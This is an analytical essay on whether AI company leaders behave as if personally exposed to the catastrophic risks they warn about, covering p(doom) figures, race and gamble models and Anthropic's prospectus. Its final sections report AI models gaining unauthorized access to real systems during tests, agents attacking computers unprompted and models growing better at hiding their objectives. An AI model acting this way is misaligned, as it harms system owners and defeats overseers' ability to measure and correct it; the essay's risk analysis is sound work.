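# Do AI Developers Act as if They Were Exposed to the Risks They Warn About?

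## What it means for a developer to be exposed

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies say that their technology could kill a very large number of people, and they keep building it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion text to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, has gone as high as 20 percent. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), meaning one person's stated probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

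Axios asks its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. An AI developer (a company that builds the most capable models, or a person who leads or works in one) would be among those harmed if its own warnings came true. This is shared exposure, the state of someone who would suffer the same harm from a product as the public would. It makes building AI while warning of catastrophe harder to explain than the conduct of a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke. It also matters for policy, because a producer who shares the danger has a private reason to be careful, and people could easily conclude that such an industry can write its own rules. In the United States, the AI industry largely does. CBS News reported that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test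 their products for safety, and in November 2026 Amodei was still outlining what a law for the most advanced models might contain.

Four companies matter most here. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which Amodei founded with six others, makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Musk merged the social network X into xAI and then xAI into the rocket company SpaceX, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX即将上市 拆分三大业务并整合AI资产* (2026), published just before SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Musk as chief executive. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics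 and nuclear war as a global priority. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that they signed voluntarily.

### Four kinds of exposure

Bodily exposure is the risk that the developer or their family could die or fall ill. Financial exposure is the money a developer would lose if the product did harm, mostly through a fall in the value of their shares. Legal exposure covers damages, fines, lost permissions and, in extreme cases, prosecution. Reputational exposure is the risk of losing the trust of customers, recruits, voters and officials.

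Bodily exposure is the only one of the four kinds that nobody can cap. Limited liability caps financial loss, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Legal exposure weakens as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay for an accident that costs more than the company is worth, and no court would remain after human extinction. Harm to people who did not decide to run the risk is an external cost, and for the largest accidents nearly all of the financial harm would be external.

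The risk-factors section of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it lists its shares, runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also lists risks involving the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. The list covers the company's financial, legal and reputational exposure fairly well. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is true, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, and a long list of risks also protects the company if they later sue, so the section's length is poor evidence of what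 anyone at Anthropic believes.

The four kinds of exposure can also conflict. A founder who slows the work down lowers the bodily risk to everyone, including the founder, but may lose money. Warning about risk can itself damage a developer's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei complains that talking about risk gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and bending regulation to its own advantage.

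### Which dangers developers share

A p(doom) combines outcomes that would affect developers very differently. From here on, "catastrophic risk" means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Even that definition covers outcomes that a chief executive could survive, and Amodei's other well-known figure, a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", is even less specific. Neither number can be read as his estimate of his own chance of dying.

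Developers share fully in one group of dangers, extinction and loss of control, because neither salary nor shares would protect them. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) and joined its board in September 2026. He expects humans to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and Axios quotes the consequence as "most people could die". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term.

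However, developers can share a danger without dreading it as others do. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking, about an AI takeover, whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Musk has said that, even if the outcome were bad for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." People who feel this way could die like everyone else, but they have less reason to be careful. These quotes don't show how common the attitude is among developers, and the same text treats outright welcome of extinction as the rarer case.

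Developers would bear only part of the harm from an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack. Amodei worries most about biology, and in the January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes, he sees a serious risk of a major attack with deaths "potentially in the millions or more". An attack that killed ten million people would be appalling, but it would kill about one person in 800, and a rich developer with warning and good doctors would probably face better odds than that. Amodei also raises the possibility of weapons that select victims by ancestry, in which case a developer's exposure would depend on which groups the attacker wanted to kill. In a cyberattack, developers would mainly share the financial losses and inconvenience. In the September 2026 essay, Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds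 of billions of dollars in damage. Most of those losses would fall on other firms.

Job loss and concentrated wealth hardly harm developers and may enrich them. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His own job as a chief executive is not among them, and AI companies hope to earn some of the money that employers stop spending on wages. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes Amodei's fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and gives an estimate of $3.7 billion for each of Anthropic's seven founders. They have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would greatly reduce their private gain if they follow through. Their remaining exposure is political. Amodei has urged other billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth because otherwise they will get a version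 "designed by a mob" (quoted in Axios, *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026).

Seizure of power is another of these risks. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) includes AI-enabled totalitarianism among the main dangers. Amodei adds, with some embarrassment, that AI companies are themselves a danger, since they could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users. A developer that seized power this way would benefit from it.

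The argument that developers "would die too" therefore applies to loss of control and, much more weakly, to pandemics. A company acting consistently in its own interest could be scrupulous about preventing loss of control and careless about unemployment.

### Five explanations

Why, then, do people who state these risks carry on? Five answers are in circulation, and each needs a short name.

The most flattering possibility is restraint, where developers believe their warnings and hold back as much as those warnings imply. They do sometimes hold back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the latest case, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the terms: a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and a 14-day wait before each new frontier model may help to improve its successor. But Amodei wants the law to require a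 wait of 60 to 90 days, so 14 days is short by his own standard.

The race explanation is that developers believe the warnings but think that stopping alone would not help, because they expect rivals to go ahead anyway. Musk has said he came to see that the technology was "happening whether I do it or not" and preferred to be a participant. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the chief executives are scared of what they are a few years from building and would like something to defuse the race, but generally do not believe that anything can. Some of the public record fits this explanation. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that several of the chief executives backed the call for a slowdown in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,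 concluded from the prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will pace its work only if the whole industry does.

Whether the premise is true is a separate dispute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that American developers should pause as soon as possible to buy time and signal seriousness to China, and should resume only if negotiations then fail. If Lifland is right, developers who give the race explanation could still be sincere but mistaken.

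On the gamble explanation, developers believe the warnings but judge the potential benefits worth the risk. Those benefits are large, and some are personal. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and he writes of a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and of his own early cancer. He would reject the word "gamble". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls it a mistake to picture AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", since the odds depend on how carefully people build. But care changes the risk without removing it, so building AI is still a gamble. Developers who trust their own care also have a reason to think the gamble is better in their hands than in a rival's.

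Some critics suspect hype, meaning that developers overstate the danger for gain. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say frightening talk raises valuations and invites regulation that suits the incumbents. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that it draws attention away from data centers and military uses while executives grow rich. Krueger calls the idea of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because the worry is decades older than Anthropic or OpenAI. The worry's age doesn't explain why a particular executive repeats it, though, and Krueger allows that they may sometimes exaggerate. Better evidence against hype comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language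 for the press and express fear in private. If they were hyping the danger, we would expect them to sound more afraid in public than in private.

The last candidate is lip service, where developers say they believe the warnings but don't let them guide what they do. Altman once remarked that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* quotes this beside a similar quip and notes that the audience laughed. *Making Sense of the Death Race* finds no grief or horror in the remark about companies, and suggests that what people say, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can differ. This is plausible, but it is offered as a guess, and people also joke about things that terrify them.

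These explanations are compatible. In a single sentence of his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first (race), the benefits are great (gamble), and AI can be built safely, with Anthropic stopping if it can't (restraint).

### How conduct can tell them apart

Since stated reasons fit several explanations at once, it is natural to turn to revealed behavior: what people do with their money, time and safety, read as evidence of what they believe. But conduct is easy to over-read. It is evidence for one explanation only if it is likelier under that explanation than under the others. The measure is the likelihood ratio,

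P(conduct | explanation A) ÷ P(conduct | explanation B),

that is, how probable the conduct would be if A were true, divided by how probable it would be if B were true. Multiply the odds you gave A against B beforehand by this ratio and you have the odds you should give afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them where they were.

Invented numbers can show how far Anthropic's training delay should count as evidence of restraint. Suppose you start out thinking restraint and hype equally likely. A company that sincerely holds back might announce such a delay with probability 30 percent. A company that trades on fear might do so with probability 20 percent, because a short, well-publicized delay is inexpensive advertising. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5, which raises the probability of restraint from 50 percent to 60. Now suppose the company had lost a major customer over the delay and had told nobody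 about it. If the sincere company's probability stays at 30 percent and the hype company's falls to 3, the ratio becomes 10 and the probability of restraint about 91 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the real delay hurt Anthropic, and the early signs did not suggest serious harm. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, although the essay containing that news also covered a good deal else.

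By the same test, the central fact that developers keep building is surprisingly weak evidence. We would expect it under the race, gamble, hype and lip-service explanations, so it doesn't help us choose among them. It counts only against a strong version of the restraint explanation. Public warnings are even less useful for telling the explanations apart, because they are likely under all five.

Each ratio compares only two explanations. The costly secret delay was strong evidence against hype, but it might be almost no help in distinguishing restraint from a race, if a company in a race could accept losing a few weeks. Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of conduct are independent, so a pledge, a delay and an essay that all come from one communications plan are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

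## Why a self-interested developer might still take the risk

Some people expect self-interest to make AI developers careful, because the developers "would die too." We can test this by imagining a developer who believes every warning, cares about nobody else and calculates correctly. If even this developer would sometimes take the risk, shared danger is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### The personal gamble

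Let the rest of the developer's life, without advanced AI, be worth 1. If the technology works, that life becomes better by a fraction b and is worth 1 + b. If it fails, which happens with probability p, the developer dies and gets nothing. Building is the better bet when (1 − p)(1 + b) is greater than 1, which rearranges to

p < b / (1 + b).

If success would make life a third better, a self-interested developer should accept any risk below 25 percent. The limit is 9 percent if life would be a tenth better, and 50 percent if it would be twice as good. The top of Amodei's range for a civilizational catastrophe was also 25 percent, so a selfish person could accept that range and keep building, provided that success would make life at least about a third better.

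For people who are already rich, more money probably wouldn't make b that large. The economist Charles Jones (2023) shows why in *The A.I. Dilemma*. By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. That ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, so society should run the AI until the ratio reaches ten and then switch it off.

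How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption matters less as people get richer. With log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, consumption has to rise 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to one in three. With a curvature of 2, where even infinite wealth brings only finite satisfaction, the AI runs for 4.5 years and the total risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on under either curvature. Jones admits that the annual risks are "completely made up", and the results are too sensitive to the assumptions to be treated as estimates.

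In a second version of the model, society accepts or refuses a single, one-off risk of extinction. These are the largest risks that Jones finds worth accepting:

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once curvature reaches 2, even infinite wealth barely changes the limit. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, changes it a great deal, because longer life comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

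This matters for developers because many of them are rich. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes twice the American average already values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption, so they would refuse the first gamble. But under Jones's equation, even a billionaire who gained nothing from further wealth would accept a risk of up to 25 percent in return for a halved death rate, because at the model's discount rate this makes their remaining life worth a third more. Longer life is also the benefit that Amodei talks about most personally.

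Jones models a planner who weighs everyone equally rather than a selfish developer. In the simpler version, each person gets the same gain and runs the same risk, so the size of the population doesn't affect the planner's choice. The results therefore also apply to a selfish person with an average share of the gains, and a developer who also expected power or fame would accept more risk. Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, finds that it is sometimes best.

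In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) justifies the risk almost entirely by the prospect of longer life. He argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest calculation assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. In the formula above, b would then be 34 and the limit 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, b would be one half and the limit 33 percent.

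Most of the paper is about when to launch a superintelligence rather than whether to. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of launching falls fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the risk is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's delay removes about two percentage points of risk, but someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. Because these almost balance, the best delay Bostrom finds is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. Humanity as a whole doesn't age, so anyone who cared only about the survival of the species could wait much longer. A selfish developer's own mortality is therefore a reason to hurry, though the argument that "they would die too" suggests the opposite.

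At least one founder of an AI company knows of the argument. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that began "Superintelligence could save and extend lives", though summarizing it doesn't mean he endorses it.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and doesn't mention consent. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. In the comments on the forum version of the paper, Jan Kulveit says that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that Bostrom's calculation leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replies that the paper explores one moral perspective, which he wouldn't endorse as the whole truth, and that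 it does discuss concern for family.

These are strong objections to a policy, but they weaken the paper less as an account of selfish choice, because a selfish developer ignores future generations and consent by definition. The weak point of that account is the figure of 1,400 years. If each year is worth 3 percent less than the one before, as in one of Bostrom's variants, the limit falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. For people who would refuse, b is below 1 even when the number of years doubles. The claim that people alive today would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon is better described as "plausible", as in one version of the paper, than as "clear", as in another.

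So a selfish developer who expects AI to lengthen life considerably could accept a risk of 20 percent or more. A developer who is already rich and expects AI to bring only more money should usually refuse.

### The external cost

Most safety decisions are smaller than whether to build at all. For example, a company might consider testing for another month to lower the risk slightly.

If a precaution cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, a developer who values their own life at $10 million should pay up to $1,000 for it (0.0001 × $10 million). Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people values their own life at $1 million, a lower figure because most people have much less to spend. Together they should pay up to $800 billion for the same precaution (0.0001 × $1 million × 8 billion).

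The developer in this example shares the danger completely but would pay only $1,000 for the precaution, because a self-interested developer considers only their own death. Being richer doesn't help much. A billionaire who valued their own life at $10 billion would pay $1 million, which is still 800,000 times too little. A company that valued the lives of its 5,000 employees at $10 million each would pay $5 million. Both would turn down a precaution that cost $100 million, even though it would be worth $800 billion to the world.

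Jones's planner and average citizen agree because, in that model, everyone shares the gains as well as the danger. The gap here is so large because the developer pays the whole cost of a precaution that benefits everyone. The gap would close if each of the 8 billion people paid the $100 that the precaution is worth to them, but arranging this takes a tax, a law or a treaty. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a small version of the same problem in a race between two players. Both deploy too early because each counts only its own loss from ruin, which is half of the total.

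### The race

A developer with a rival close behind may also believe that stopping would make them less safe. Suppose the developer thinks that building carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. They also think that if they stop, there is a 95 percent chance that a more careless rival will build anyway, with a 22 percent risk. Stopping then leaves a risk of 0.95 × 22 = 20.9 percent, so building is safer by 0.9 percentage points, even for someone with no money or extra years to gain.

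This "a rival would be worse" argument depends on a very small difference in care. If the rival were as careful as the developer, stopping would lower the risk to 19 percent. The argument also assumes that the developer's AI would replace the rival's. If both companies build and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 38 percent, and stopping looks much better. Several companies are building the most capable models side by side today, so this assumption needs a defense. The usual defense is that whoever reaches superintelligence first will be able to stop or control the others.

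Two rivals can each believe that the other is the careless one. Suppose each would actually run a 22 percent risk but estimates its own at 20 percent. Each continues because it thinks stopping would be more dangerous, but stopping would have cut the risk from 22 percent to 20.9. *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives a good reason to expect such mistakes, because people who overestimate their chances are more likely to found a company. It compares AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of running into obstacles at 20 percent at worst. It also points out that OpenAI's founders didn't cite the danger of China building AI first when they started, which suggests that some developers adopted this reason after they had already decided to build AI.

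*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

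In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and a disaster is worth 0 to every team, so every team is fully exposed to a disaster, whichever team causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The race settles where the gain equals the loss, at

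s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With μ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
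| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the risk rises when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know who is ahead. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that knows another team is close behind. The risk falls when μ is larger, because capability then decides the race and skimping on safety gains less. The percentages show that teams with as much to lose as everyone else can still settle on a dangerously low level of safety, but the exact figures mean little because nobody can measure enmity on this scale.

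Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team judges its own risk correctly. If each team instead underestimates its risk by a tenth, in the race between two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, cutting safety seems to add less risk and winning seems more valuable. The equilibrium level of safety then drops from 0.50 to 0.39, and the true risk rises from 50 percent to 61 percent. If each team thinks its risk is half what it really is, both give up precautions altogether. Sharing the danger doesn't correct the error, because the teams don't know they are in that much danger.

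Tan argues that some races would continue however terrible the danger. Let W be the value of coming first, L the value of coming second, D the damage from ruin and q its probability. A player who deploys expects W − qD, and one who waits expects L − qD. The difference is W − L, because the expected damage is the same in both cases and cancels out, however large it is. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a net loss, and finds that this region grows as ruin gets more damaging.

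But D drops out only because q is the same in both cases. If waiting lowered the probability of ruin by one percentage point, the difference would be W − L − 0.01D, and a large enough D would stop the race. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the benefit of coming first. According to Tan, the results differ because players in the earlier model choose before the race begins, while players in his are already racing and assume the opponent will accelerate.

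*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does, but when it is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if others paused too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where another step would raise the risk of disaster by a larger percentage than it would raise the firm's future profits. This restrains the firms somewhat, but they consider only their own profits and not the harm a disaster would do to others.

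Whether the firms stop also depends on information and trust. They may race until disaster is certain if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Quick news that a rival has stopped usually helps, but at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. In the older model, news about who is ahead makes the race more dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 AI company employees have signed a petition acknowledging that no company can slow down alone.

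### What can push the other way

Real developers differ from the imaginary one, and some of the differences, such as age, favor caution. If AI would add 20 good years, someone with 15 years left should accept a risk of up to 57 percent, but someone with 55 years left should accept only up to 27 percent. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. Rich, healthy developers are in the second group, so self-interest should make them more careful than the average person, unless the prospect of money or fame outweighs the risk for them.

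Having children lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose a parent has 40 years left, has two children with 75 each, and values each child's life as much as their own. An AI that gave all three another 20 years would raise the family's total from 190 years to 250, and the acceptable risk would be 24 percent, compared with 33 percent for the parent alone. Bostrom answers that people also love their aging parents, who would gain from an early launch, so concern for family might be "roughly a wash". That may be right for a whole population, but a developer with small children and no living parents has more reason to wait.

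Altruism could matter far more than either. The precaution in the earlier example was worth $1,000 to a selfish developer. If the developer also gives each stranger's life one millionth of the weight that the stranger gives it, the precaution is worth about $800,000 to them. So even a faint concern for other people is a much stronger motive for caution than the fear of one's own death, because there are so many other people.

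Altruism can also be a reason to build AI quickly, so altruistic developers could disagree completely about how fast to go. Someone who is moved by 170,000 deaths a day and thinks AI would prevent most of them will want it soon. Jones finds that giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth, but can push it above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate.

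Fear of blame deters developers most when an accident would leave survivors. Nobody would be around to blame a developer for extinction, but a developer can't be sure beforehand that a failure would kill everyone. Tan argues that, because of this uncertainty, legal liability could deter even reckless deployment that risks extinction. This is a fair point, but fear of blame can also encourage risk-taking. An executive who delays a product and loses the market to a rival will face angry investors within months, and nobody can easily prove that the delay prevented a disaster.

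Being exposed to the danger would adequately restrain a selfish developer only under demanding assumptions. The developer would have to share the danger fully and gain no more from success than other people do. They would also have to judge the risk correctly, lose almost nothing by being more careful, and expect slowing down to reduce the danger. These conditions can all hold at once. Suppose an engineer finds a fault that could let a dangerous system escape, can fix it in an hour, and has rivals who are all more than a year behind. That engineer has every selfish reason to fix it. But if the repair takes six months and costs a billion dollars while a competitor catches up, a developer's fear for their own life is a poor reason to expect them to make it.

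## What AI leaders say about the risk

Whether a selfish developer should build AI depends heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Several real developers have given figures, which the press tends to print side by side even though they refer to different outcomes and time frames. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gave a figure for human extinction within ten years. Amodei gave one for things going "really, really badly" at no particular date. Altman and Hassabis have signed a warning that contains no number.

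### The record since 2015

The main dated statements come mostly from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), from Axios' later article on the extinction debate, and from Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

| Date | Speaker | Outcome | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman | End of humanity | "probably the greatest threat" | None |
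| June 2015 | Altman | "the end of the world" | "probably, most likely" | None |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Extinction | None | None |
| November 2023 | Altman | Extinction | Doesn't expect it | None |
| By September 2025 | Musk | p(doom), not defined further | Up to 20% | None |
| September 2025 | Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | Human extinction | Over 10% | 10 years |
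| September 2026 | Amodei | AI agents take over the internet | "could" | 6 to 12 months |

Hubinger's figure of 10 percent over ten years is the easiest to use, because he named an outcome and a deadline. He gave it in a post backing Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His figure works out to about 1 percent a year, the same as the hypothetical annual risk Jones used in *The A.I. Dilemma*. It is less precise than it looks, because, as Axios points out, 10 percent can be a lab's shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

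Amodei's 25 percent is vaguer. On stage in Washington on September 17, 2025, he was asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. He gave a 25 percent chance that things go really badly and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". The two add up to 100, which leaves no chance of a mediocre future, so he probably did not mean this literally. Extinction would certainly count as going really badly, but a permanent dictatorship might too. His older range of 10 to 25 percent was for civilization going "quite catastrophically wrong", but Nolan presents it as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

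Since then Amodei's warnings have become more urgent and less numerical. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but said he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". In September he gave the deadline in the table. He named two reasons for the change: AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Two months later he wrote that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does more to assert that AI will turn out well than to argue for it.

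Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 percent risk is consistent with the risk being very small if people, including him, make the right choices. If the risk were 2 percent with the right choices and 50 percent with bad ones, an overall risk of 25 percent would imply a 48 percent chance of bad choices. Even if bad choices made disaster certain, the chance of them would still have to be about 23 percent. So unless Amodei has lowered his estimate since 2025, he must think bad choices are fairly likely.

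Altman's public statements moved toward optimism for years. In February 2015, on his blog, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The joke about the end of the world and great companies followed in June, while he was co-founding OpenAI. By November 2023 he was telling an interviewer that "we're heading towards the best world ever", and in a blog post of September 2024, *The Intelligence Age*, the only downside he specified was upheaval in the labor market. Lovely links the change to OpenAI's approach to profitability and Altman's approach to power, but allows that his views may really have changed as the technology developed. The movement hasn't been all one way. In September 2026 both Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

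Musk's 20 percent is the top of his range. In July 2025, after releasing the model Grok 4, he said the outcome would "most likely" be good, which is consistent with that figure. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement and said in January 2026 that he would favor a pause if others paused, but we can't infer from either how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

The 2023 statement gives no probability, date or cause for extinction, so signing it reveals very little about what a person believes. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign it sincerely, because that is a high risk when everyone might die.

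None of these speakers dwells on their own death. Hubinger's "all humans" includes him, as does the "we" when Altman says he doesn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Musk came closest when he said he would like to be alive to see even a bad outcome, but that expresses a wish to watch more than a fear of dying. Amodei writes about his own cancer and his father's death, but as reasons to build AI. None of them mentions children, though public figures often keep their families out of interviews, so the omission is little evidence of what they feel. It does mean that we can't tell from their public warnings whether sharing the risk worries them.

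### What Anthropic tells investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's prospectus as saying that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shortly before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the lawyers would handle it.

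Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The complaint is fair on extinction, because the company reports that some people are worried without saying whether it agrees. The head of one of its main safety teams had written "we really do earnestly believe" less than two months earlier.

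Anthropic is much more direct elsewhere in its risk factors. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own. It also warns that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan quotes that passage and another in which Anthropic says its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine this work. The entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses if something goes badly enough wrong.

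Those prospectus passages explain how a loss of control might begin but much less about how it might end, because a prospectus is about what could happen to the investment. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's warning that AI may progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which the company says could adversely affect its business.

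Mowshowitz is right about extinction but too harsh if the charge covers the danger in general. Mills calls the same document "unusually candid", and the two disagree mainly because they compare it with different things. It is startling next to other companies' prospectuses but mild next to Hubinger's post.

The wording also became more urgent within a week. In an amendment of November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This statement is much more specific than the sentence about existential risk.

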